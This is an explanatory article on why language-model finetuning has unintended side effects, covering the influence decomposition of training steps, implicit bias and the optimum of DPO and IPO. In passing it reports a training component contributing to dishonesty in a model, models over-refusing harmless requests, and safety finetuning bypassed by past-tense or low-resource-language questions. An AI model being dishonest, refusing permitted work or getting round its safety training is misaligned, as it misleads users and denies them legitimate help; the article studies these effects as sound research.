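# Unexpected side effects of language model finetuning and the role of training dynamics

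## What finetuning is, and two ways to explain its side effects

Finetuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, to make the answers more useful or safer, and sometimes to remove knowledge. Other behaviour tends to change too. A side effect is a change that the developers did not ask for through their choice of examples or objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers). For example, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left a business-skills component out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7.

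Researchers explain side effects in two broad ways. Some follow training step by step to find the updates that caused them. Others work out what the best possible solution to the training problem looks like, without following the steps.

### How a language model predicts and learns

A language model takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It first produces a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

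pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since the probabilities at each position always sum to one, one token can lose probability only if another gains it.

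Training also needs a measure of error. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the second token in the toy example is the correct one, the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41; a model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter θ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and moves each parameter a little way downhill:

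θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The slope for each token's logit is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. In the example, the slopes are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. If the logits were the parameters and η were 1, a single step would move the probabilities to 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087.

In a real network, the same parameters produce the logits for every prompt, so a training step that improves one answer also shifts others. This sharing is why finetuning works on questions outside its data and why it has side effects.

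Researchers measure how far a model has drifted by comparing it with a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken before the current training stage. The common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as p puts more probability where q has little. The single step above produces a KL divergence of about 0.22 from the starting distribution. Many finetuning methods penalize this divergence to keep the model close to its reference.

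### The main kinds of finetuning and what goes wrong

Supervised finetuning (SFT) uses the cross-entropy loss just described to raise the probability of given answers to given prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlearning is training meant to remove the influence of chosen data, called the forget set, often by lowering the probability of that text.

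Training answers are on-policy if the current model has just produced them, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as human writers or another model. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, point out that off-policy answers, both preferred and rejected, tend to have low probability under the current model, whereas a model's own samples are fairly probable because they are drawn from its own distribution. This difference does little harm when training only raises the probability of answers, but it becomes important when training also lowers the probability of some.

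The side effects to explain are these:

- After supervised finetuning a model may state more false facts, sometimes by answering one question with material from the answer to another.
- Pushing down an answer that was already unlikely can move probability onto whatever output was already the likeliest (the squeezing effect).
- During preference training the preferred answers can themselves become less likely (likelihood displacement).
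- Unlearning can damage general abilities, to the point where the model produces broken text.
- Training can strengthen a model's prior habits, or its tendency to favour its own outputs. Both go by the name of self-bias, though they are different things.
- Finetuning on one task can erode skills from earlier training, including the refusal of harmful requests.
- Training on a narrow subject can change behaviour on subjects that the data never touched.

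### Where the updates lead, and where the optimum lies

An optimum explanation shows that the model that would score best on the training objective has the unwanted property. Suppose a developer grades answers so that a confident guess scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. The best-scoring model guesses, and any training procedure that optimizes the objective well enough will produce a model close to it, whatever the order of the examples. Such an explanation is attractive because it is general, and it implies that the way to fix the problem is to change the objective.

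A path explanation starts from a particular model and follows its updates, taking into account the order of the examples, which answers were already likely, and how much each update changed answers to other prompts. It can explain behaviour that is absent from the objective's best solution. It also suggests different fixes, such as changing the learning rate, the starting model or the order of the data, or stopping earlier. Its weakness is that an account of the updates is easy to construct after the fact and may hold only for the run that was observed.

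If training always arrived at a single best solution, the path would only matter as a matter of detail. But large models have far more parameters than their finetuning data can pin down, so many different settings reach the same loss. One equation in two unknowns is enough to see the consequence. Let the "model" have parameters w₁ and w₂, and let the only training example demand that

w₁ + 2w₂ = 10

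Every point on a line satisfies this. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the parameters along the direction (1, 2), because the gradient of the loss on this example always lies along it. Each step also halves the remaining error.

| Step | Start at (0, 0) | w₁ + 2w₂ | Start at (5, 0) | w₁ + 2w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (5, 0) | 5 |
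| 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | (5.5, 1) | 7.5 |
| 2 | (1.5, 3) | 7.5 | (5.75, 1.5) | 8.75 |
| Limit | (2, 4) | 10 | (6, 2) | 10 |

Both runs end with zero loss, but the two models give different answers to a question that was not in the training data. Asked for w₁ + w₂, the first gives 6 and the second gives 8. The objective can't explain the difference, since both solutions have the same loss. The starting point explains it completely, because gradient descent never changes 2w₁ − w₂, which stays at 0 in the first run and at 10 in the second.

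In each run, gradient descent reached the solution nearest to where it began. *Direction Matters* (2020) states this for linear regression in general. Every update lies in the span of the data, so the parameters never move in the remaining directions. If the learning rate allows the method to converge, it ends at the closest to the initialization of the solutions that minimize the loss. From a start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm, for which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the formula Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Here X is (1, 2) and y is 10, so the formula returns (2, 4), as in the table. The loss has no term for distance or size. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) stresses that the choice of initialization can have the effect a developer might otherwise get from an explicit penalty.

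Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to select one solution among many that the objective scores equally. It links the two kinds of explanation because it lets a fact about how training proceeds be restated as a property of the final model. An explanation based on the optimum can then specify the best solution nearest the starting model, instead of any best solution. This has some appeal for finetuning, where the starting model is the pretrained one and the rule would be "fit the new data with the smallest change".

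It would be a mistake to rely heavily on that rule, because the theorem concerns linear regression, and even slightly more complex models are hard to analyze. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes earlier work on matrix factorization, which amounts to a two-layer network with linear activations. In that work, researchers found evidence for a simple rule only when training started infinitesimally close to zero and took infinitesimally small steps. They could not characterize the bias for ordinary starting points and step sizes. Language models differ from linear regression far more than these networks do.

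In practice, developers also stop training early. Ren (2025) objects in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that many theories assume convergence to a global optimum or training to completion, while practitioners stop when performance on held-out data is good enough. In the small example, a developer who stops after two steps from (0, 0) gets (1.5, 3), which isn't a solution. The properties of that point depend on where training starts, the learning rate and when training stops.

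Some objectives, such as cross-entropy with a single correct answer, also have no finite best solution. With two tokens whose logits differ by m in favour of the correct one, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss is 0.0067 when m is 5 and 0.000045 when m is 10, but it never reaches zero, so gradient descent always pushes m higher. The DPO loss likewise keeps falling as the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer grows.

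When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, training makes its parameters grow without limit, and only their direction matters in the end. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) finds that, for linear networks, this final direction does not depend on the initialization, whereas the end point in regression does. Theorists can therefore sometimes predict exactly where endless training would lead, but a finetuning run of a few epochs (passes through the data) stops far short of that limit, and its result still depends heavily on the starting model.

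Experiments can partly settle how much the path matters in a given case. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training, so one test is to repeat the run with another random seed or data order and see whether the behaviour changes. A change would show that the objective isn't the whole explanation. Agreement between runs wouldn't rule out path dependence, because finetuning runs usually start from the same pretrained model, and this may be why they agree. *Speculative Inferences About Path Dependence in LLM* extrapolates from smaller models to argue that supervised finetuning of the largest ones is probably path-dependent. Its author wrote it in about two hours and describes the hypotheses as open to experiment, so it's best treated as conjecture.

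### The case for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for studying the path a model takes through training. They criticise the habit of asking how further finetuning could remove a bad behaviour before asking why it arose. They call this "fix it in post", after the film-makers' phrase for leaving problems to the editing stage. As evidence that such fixes are shallow, they cite work in which safety finetuning failed after further finetuning on harmless data, or when questions were asked in the past tense or in languages with little training data. They propose treating a finished model as a snapshot of a process, and judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before a run ends, intervene during the run, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property they want.

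Some of their examples show that the training path carries information that finished models lack. In one study of memorization, partly trained copies of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages the final model would memorize, though the researchers judged even this method insufficient. Another example is data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples that caused a behaviour. One can ask how an example would affect the model on average if developers reshuffled the data and retrained, or how it affected this particular model, given the order of its training data. Data from late in training have more influence, so the answers differ, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two questions. Chen's *Misleading Endpoints* gives a related case, in which a common interpretability artifact looks unrelated to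 performance at the end of training but has a causal link to the strategies that the model learns at the beginning.

Biderman and colleagues also answer several objections to their position. They reply that engineering alone works but gives little guidance when the scale or setting changes. They point to regularities that already support prediction as evidence that networks are not too complex for theory. They doubt that automated research would count as understanding if its results stayed opaque. They accept that developers under deployment pressure need quick mitigations, but argue that many recurring safety failures come from relying on them. Their evidence does not fully support that last claim. Most of their successful examples also come from pretraining. The best of these, the scaling laws that forecast a model's final loss from its size and compute budget, don't require an account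 of the individual updates.

The main proponents of the path view make a weaker claim about finetuning. Ren and Sutherland study how a model's prediction on one example changes after a gradient step on another. They contrast this with analyses of training targets or of the state at the end of training, but call their perspective "complementary" to the study of where algorithms converge. Ren's thesis likewise describes both rigorous convergence theory and approximate, physics-style theory as essential. Ren and Sutherland use their approach to propose explanations for hallucination after SFT, repetitive text after preference training, and the fall in probability of both good and bad answers during off-policy DPO. They call the hallucination explanation "hypothetical", and they tested their analysis on fairly small models of at most 2.8 billion parameters.

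*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) later extended this analysis to models that handle images as well as text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to models that refuse harmless requests, and simplifies it by tracking only the first token of the answer. The underlying mathematics is an approximation for a single small training step. Ren argues that the terms it keeps dominate over short stretches of training, but concedes that the terms it omits can matter over long ones and leaves closer study of them to future work.

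## How one training step changes the answers to other prompts

In the two-parameter model of the previous section, the first training step from (0, 0) raised w₁ + 2w₂ from 0 to 5. It also raised w₁ + w₂ from 0 to 3, although no training example included w₁ + w₂. The training example weights the parameters by (1, 2) and w₁ + w₂ weights them by (1, 1), so their overlap is 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. The model answered 0 on the training example when the target was 10, so its error was −10. The change in w₁ + w₂ is minus the learning rate times the overlap times the error, which is −0.1 × 3 × (−10) = 3. For 2w₁ − w₂, the overlap is 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so training never changed it.

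Ren and Sutherland do the same calculation for networks that output probabilities. Writing xᵤ for the updating example, on which the model takes a gradient step, and xₒ for the observing example, whose prediction they watch, they arrive at the influence decomposition:

Δ log p(xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ)

The left side lists the change in log-probability for every token in the vocabulary. A change of +0.1 multiplies a probability by about 1.1. On the right, G is the error on the training prompt, and K is the overlap, which is now a table of numbers because the network has many outputs. A accounts for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, and it had no counterpart in the two-parameter model.

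### Where the formula comes from

The derivation needs only a linear approximation and the chain rule. If a training step changes the parameters θ by a small amount, the log-probabilities on the observed prompt change by roughly their slope times that amount:

Δ log p(xₒ) ≈ ∇θ log p(xₒ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

Gradient descent fixes the second factor. The loss depends on the parameters only through the logits on the training prompt, so the step is

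θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −η J(xᵤ)ᵀ G(xᵤ)

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters at prompt x. It has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns, one for each parameter. G(xᵤ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. On the observed prompt, too, the parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits, so ∇θ log p(xₒ) = A(xₒ) J(xₒ). Multiplying this by the parameter update, −η J(xᵤ)ᵀ G(xᵤ), gives −η A(xₒ) J(xₒ) J(xᵤ)ᵀ G(xᵤ), where the product J(xₒ) J(xᵤ)ᵀ is called K.

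The approximation drops terms of order η², so halving the learning rate halves the predicted change and cuts the prediction's error to about a quarter.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, starting with G. For the cross-entropy loss, G is the model's predicted probabilities on the training prompt minus the target (1 for the correct token, 0 for the rest). G is large when the model is badly wrong and shrinks as the model learns the example. The choice of loss affects the formula mainly through G, so Ren and Sutherland can extend the analysis to other finetuning methods by working out a new G for each.

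The similarity term K is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives how strongly a push on logit j at the training prompt moves logit i at the observed prompt. Theorists call it the empirical neural tangent kernel, "empirical" because it comes from an actual network at its current parameters. If only the last layer trains, K is the inner product of the two prompts' hidden feature vectors, which the earlier layers produce, times the identity matrix. In that case, prompts with orthogonal vectors don't affect each other, and if the vectors point in opposite directions, pushing a logit up at one prompt pushes the same logit down at the other. When all layers train, a push on one token's logit can also move the logits of other tokens.

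Ren measures the overall strength of K by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A large norm means that training on the first prompt strongly affects the second, but because the norm has no sign, it doesn't indicate whether any particular answer becomes more or less likely.

The normalizing term is A = I − 1pᵀ, where p is the current prediction on the observed prompt. Multiplying logit changes by A subtracts their average, weighted by p. A token gains probability if its logit rises by more than this average, or falls by less. Changing every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ren describes A as self-stabilizing because an update toward what the model already predicts has less effect than one toward an unlikely prediction.

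### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the training target is token 1, and the learning rate times K is 0.1 times the identity matrix.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the training prompt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error G | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Logit change on the observed prompt | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Prediction on the observed prompt before the step | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
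| Change in log-probability | +0.113 | −0.017 | +0.003 |

The weighted average of the logit changes is 0.1 × 0.08 − 0.7 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.03 = −0.033. Subtracting it from each logit change gives the last row.

The training step lowered token 3's logit, but token 3 still gained a little probability on the observed prompt. This happened because token 2 started with a probability of 0.7, and the larger fall in its logit pulled the average logit change below token 3's change of −0.03. On the training prompt, with the same K, token 3's log-probability would have fallen by 0.012. A single update can therefore make an answer less likely on one prompt and more likely on another, even if the network moves the logits in the same way on both, because the starting predictions differ. This is one reason why the same finetuning data can have different side effects on different models.

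### How influences add up over training

Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the one-step effect with LeNet, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They train on one image of a 4 and look at the predictions for other images. For another 4, the probability of "4" rises, as intended. It also rises for a 9, where "4" is the wrong answer, because the network's gradients for the 9 and the training image are similar. For a 0, almost nothing changes. Ren used an unusually large learning rate to make the changes visible, so the demonstration shows their direction and relative size better than it tests the approximation.

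Over many steps, these influences add up to what Ren calls the pairing effect. The network gives extra probability to "9" for images of 4s and to "4" for images of 9s, and the same happens with 5 and 3 and with 8 and 5. These pairs alone are weak evidence for a path explanation, because some handwritten 4s look like 9s and even an ideal classifier would give both digits some probability. Ren also reports that the pattern gradually fades as the network approaches convergence, which is stronger evidence. An analysis of the final network would therefore largely miss the pattern, but a model whose training stopped early would still have it.

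The accumulation argument depends on K being fairly stable, because influences that kept changing direction would tend to cancel. Ren and Sutherland checked this on MNIST by computing K for every pair among 200 images, 20 of each digit, at every epoch of a 1,000-epoch run. K was erratic for the first 30 or so epochs. After that, its norms still changed considerably, but the ranking of digits by how strongly a given digit influenced them stayed fairly stable. K changed far less in the last 200 epochs than at the beginning, and Ren and Sutherland liken this late stage to finetuning. The comparison is loose, because late in the MNIST run the network was still seeing the same images, most of which it had already learned, whereas finetuning brings new data on which the errors may be large.

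If K and A hold roughly still for one pass through the data, the influences on an example that is itself in the training set simply add up:

Δ log p(xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) [K(xₒ, xₒ) G(xₒ) + Σ K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ)]

The first term in the brackets is the example's effect on itself, and the sum is the combined effect of all the others. Ren uses this split to explain why predictions for hard examples follow a "zig-zag" path. He trained a small network on artificial data with three classes, for which he could calculate the true probability of each class for every input. Some inputs lay close to the centre of one class but had the label of another. The network's predictions for these inputs first moved towards the true probabilities, then turned towards the wrong label. Early in training, all the errors G are of similar size, so an example's many correctly labelled neighbours outweigh its own label. As the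 network learns the neighbours, their errors shrink and so does their effect, until the example's own label has more influence. For easy examples, both effects point the same way, so the prediction moves straight to the label. By the end of training, the network has memorized the wrong labels of inputs it had got right earlier. Ren notes that stopping at the turning point is a natural remedy.

### From single tokens to whole answers

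An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but a language model's answer is a sequence of predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. A formula that compares two fixed inputs therefore seems not to apply to language models.

Two standard features of training, teacher forcing and the causal mask, avoid the problem. With teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a training answer from the earlier tokens of that answer, not from tokens it generated itself. If the training answer is "Canberra is the capital", the model learns to predict "is" after "Canberra", even though it might have started its own answer with "Sydney". The causal mask hides all later tokens from each position, so the network can process the prompt and the whole answer in one pass while still basing each prediction only on the tokens before it.

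With both in place, Ren and Sutherland join the prompt and the answer into one fixed input, χ, and treat each position as a separate prediction. The change at position m of an observed answer is then

Δ log pₘ(χₒ) ≈ −η Σₗ Aₘ(χₒ) Kₘₗ(χₒ, χᵤ) Gₗ(χᵤ)

where l runs over the positions of the training answer. Every token that the model trains on can influence every token of the answer under observation.

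K now depends on the answers as well as the prompts. Researchers can therefore ask how learning one answer to a question affects a different answer to the same question, or the same answer to an unrelated question. Small effects on each token also add up over a long answer. If each of an answer's 20 tokens gains 0.05 in log-probability, the whole answer gains 1 and becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

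Longer answers are also harder to track. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, too many to follow. Ren and Sutherland track a few kinds of answer chosen beforehand, such as paraphrases of the training answer and answers to other questions. If probability moves to an answer outside this list, they can see that the listed answers lost it but not where it went. Even the first-token shortcut in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* needs a further approximation to fit the calculation into GPU memory. The shortcut suits refusals, which often show in their opening words, but would work less well for factual errors, which can appear anywhere in an answer.

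### How far the approximation holds

The formula is accurate only for small steps, and the three-token example gives a rough idea of how small. When the learning rate times K is 0.1, recalculating the probabilities exactly from the new logits gives log-probability changes of +0.112, −0.018 and +0.002, very close to the formula's values. The next calculation uses a step ten times as large.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
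|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | +1.13 | −0.17 | +0.03 |
| Exact | +1.03 | −0.27 | −0.07 |

The formula still gets the main effect about right, but it gives the wrong sign for token 3. Side effects are often small changes like this one, so the approximation is most likely to be wrong about them. In a real network, the logits are also nonlinear in the parameters, which adds to the error.

A finetuning run has hundreds or thousands of steps, and explaining each one correctly doesn't necessarily explain the whole run. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) raises this objection for reinforcement learning, arguing that analyzing individual gradient updates gives fine-grained insight into changes in probability but misses how the model evolves cumulatively. It instead records how probability moves among the most likely candidate tokens throughout training. The objection is especially strong when a model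 trains on its own answers, because each update then changes the data for the next one. Ren and Sutherland avoid this case in their preference-training experiments, noting that the answers used in on-policy training change from one generation to the next, which makes it hard to follow the run with a fixed set of test answers.

The one-step formula holds whether or not K is stable during training, but explanations of a whole run depend on K being stable enough. K is provably almost constant for very wide networks with suitable initial parameters and very small learning rates. Ren and Sutherland concede that full constancy might be too strong an assumption for finetuning. They rely on the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable.

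Testing even this is hard, because K is enormous. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table of slopes J at a single token position has about 140 trillion entries. Ren and Sutherland therefore calculated a lower bound on the size of K from quantities that they could measure:

‖Δ log p‖² / (‖A‖² ‖G‖²) ≤ η² ‖K‖²

They tracked this bound and the average direction of the changes during supervised finetuning and DPO, and found both relatively stable. This is encouraging but falls well short of a direct measurement of K, which could vary a good deal above a steady lower bound. In the three-token example, the left side is 0.0051 and the right side is 0.03, so the bound is only about a sixth of the true value. The bound can also change when K doesn't. If the observed prediction were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and everything else stayed the same, the left side would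 rise by more than 40%, to 0.0073.

A large K between two answers can mean that training on one raises the other's probability or that it lowers it. Ren and Sutherland found that a random jumble of words became less probable during finetuning. They expected K between the jumble and a normal answer to be very small, and explained the fall by saying that the jumble got no upward pull from the training answer and so lost probability as that answer gained it. But if K were zero, the formula would predict no change. K has to be well above zero for the jumble to lose probability, and the lower bound did turn out to be large for jumbled text, especially late in finetuning. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the model is in the same position for both at the first token, and raising the probability of one opening word lowers that of the others.

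The explanation also risks being circular. Researchers who can't compute K may call two answers similar because training on one affected the other, and then cite that similarity as the explanation. Human judgement is an uncertain substitute for K. On MNIST, the network's similarities mostly match what people see, but Ren and Sutherland found that their language models treated texts written by ChatGPT as very similar to each other regardless of content. The explanation is more convincing when it predicts a checkable pattern before the run, for instance that an answer will first gain probability and then lose it.

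The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually finetune language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps. In the two-parameter model, Adam's first step moves both parameters by about the same amount, because it divides each gradient by its own size. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model goes from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), and 2w₁ − w₂, which gradient descent never changes, rises from 0 to 0.1. So under Adam, training on one prompt can change the answer to another even when K is zero for that pair.

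K can include Adam's rescaling, but the rescaling depends on past gradients, so the similarity of two prompts would then depend on the history of the run. Momentum is a further complication, because part of each step comes from earlier examples and the resulting change in the model's answers can't be attributed entirely to the latest one. Ren acknowledges that his analysis has no equivalent of momentum and suggests adding it in future work. The gap matters less for broad patterns, such as errors that shrink as the model learns an example, than for claims about which prompt affected which.

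Ren and Sutherland finetuned small models from two families, Pythia and Qwen1.5, and found the same main trends in all of them, so the trends are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model's pretraining. However, the models ranged only from 410 million parameters to about seven times that size. The theory for very wide networks doesn't show that K becomes steadier in larger models during finetuning, because it assumes that training starts from suitably chosen random parameters rather than pretrained ones.

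## What the best solution of a finetuning objective looks like

The influence decomposition describes one update at a time. An explanation of preference training based on the optimum starts instead from a short formula for the model that scores best on the objective. DPO is based on the same formula.

### Reward with a penalty for drift

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty discourages drift from the reference model. For a prompt x, the quantity to maximize is

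E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖πref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives to answer y, πref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Researchers call π the policy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution in a few lines. They define a candidate policy

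π\*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference policy times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1.

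Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best policy, β = 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Answer B has a higher reward than the reference model's average of 0.7, but at β = 0.5 it loses almost half its probability because C gains so much. One explanation of why finetuned models lose diversity is based on this concentration of probability on the top answer.

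The derivation allows π to be any distribution, as if every prompt had its own parameters, so the best answer to one prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. The formula for π\* has no counterpart to the similarity term K, through which training on one prompt changed the answers to others in the previous section.

### How DPO turns the solution into a loss

Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards. If π\* is the best policy for some reward, then the reward must be

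r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. It disappears when the reward appears only as a difference between two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences has this property. It gives each answer a score and sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Putting the policy's implied rewards into this model and taking minus the logarithm gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋:

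L = −log σ(β × gap), where gap = log(π(y₊)/πref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/πref(y₋))

In the table, with β = 1, the best policy raises the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.529 and lowers that of B from 0.30 to 0.292. Their log-ratios are 0.97 and −0.03, which differ by 1, the same as the difference in reward. A developer can therefore minimize L on a fixed set of comparisons and, in principle, get the RLHF solution without a reward model or any sampling during training.

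Getting the intended solution this way depends on several assumptions:

- **A single score per answer explains every comparison.** Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference implies a score difference of 1, so Bradley–Terry requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no scores fit, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that a larger network cannot remove this error.
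- **The data cover every answer.** *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one best policy when both the sampling of answers and the reference model give every answer some probability.
- **The network can represent the solution.** *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that it usually can't. The best policy within reach then depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, and it may reverse a preference or earn a lower average reward than the model had before training.
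- **Training continues to the minimum.** Developers usually stop earlier.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the first assumption fails and preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, as long as the reward model's loss has a minimum. Both methods then fit the same imperfect scores.

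### A loss that depends only on a gap

The loss depends on the two answers' probabilities only through the difference between their log-ratios. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.10, and β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.693 |
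| Policy 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.626 |
| Policy 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 4.61 | 0.489 |

A developer would want Policy 1, but Policy 2 has the lower loss because it makes the rejected answer a thousand times less likely than before. It also makes the preferred answer ten times less likely, and it almost always gives an answer that was not in any comparison. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes more generally that pushing the rejected answer's probability close to zero gives the lowest loss almost regardless of the preferred answer's probability.

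Even when the gap is fixed, many pairs of probabilities can produce it. The probabilities 0.20 and 0.05 give a gap of 1.39, but so do 0.04 and 0.01, or 0.004 and 0.001. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities, whose solutions form a line that runs down to the point where both are zero. This is the same situation as the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 10 in the first section, where the starting point determined the solution.

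Training would not lead to Policy 2 in the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit and these logits are the parameters. The gap depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected logits, so each gradient step raises the preferred logit, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The preferred answer can therefore only become more likely. When the gap reaches 4.61, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.55, the rejected answer 0.0055 and all the others combined 0.44.

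The objective allows the collapse, but this form of training never produces it. Real networks share parameters between answers, and researchers have measured preferred answers losing probability during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) attributes these losses to preferred and rejected answers whose internal representations in the network are too similar. The DPO loss has no term for that similarity. Analyzing the optimum can therefore show that the objective allows a side effect, but predicting whether it will occur takes some knowledge of the network and its updates. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise observes that two policies can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability very differently.

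### Preferences that always point one way

In the examples so far, the gap to aim for was finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues examine what happens when people always prefer one answer to another. Bradley–Terry can give this preference a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large β is.

If a reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two answers, and people prefer the first with probability q, the best policy makes the first answer (q/(1−q))^(1/β) times as likely as the second.

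| How often people prefer the first answer | Its best probability, β = 1 | Its best probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 99.9999% | 0.999999 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With β = 10, the penalty keeps the policy fairly close to the reference even when only one person in a million disagrees. When nobody disagrees, the penalty has no effect on the optimum.

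Such unanimity is rare among people but common in datasets. A pair compared only once is always unanimous. If people prefer the better answer 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested how this affects DPO, using three possible answers and one comparison per pair, with one answer beating both others. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO converged to always giving the winning answer at every penalty strength they tried.

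Language-model training rarely reaches that limit, and β affects the result before then. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.01, β times the gap must reach about 4.6. With β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, this means the ratio of preferred to rejected probability has grown about 10,000-fold. With β = 0.1, it has grown about 10²⁰-fold. A developer who stops at a given loss will therefore end much closer to the reference model with the larger β, although both settings have the same optimum, where the gap is infinite.

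Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also use incomplete training to explain why RLHF may overfit less than DPO. In theory, RLHF's reward model should assign infinite rewards when preferences are unanimous. In practice it underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Their other arguments are about the optimum, but this one depends on the training path, because it requires the reward model to fall short of its own optimum.

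Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes the objective. The loss for each pair becomes

(gap − 1/(2β))²

which has a finite target. For the two answers above, with unanimous preferences, IPO's best probability for the winner is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.51 when β is 10. Stronger regularization now keeps the policy closer to the reference, as it should.

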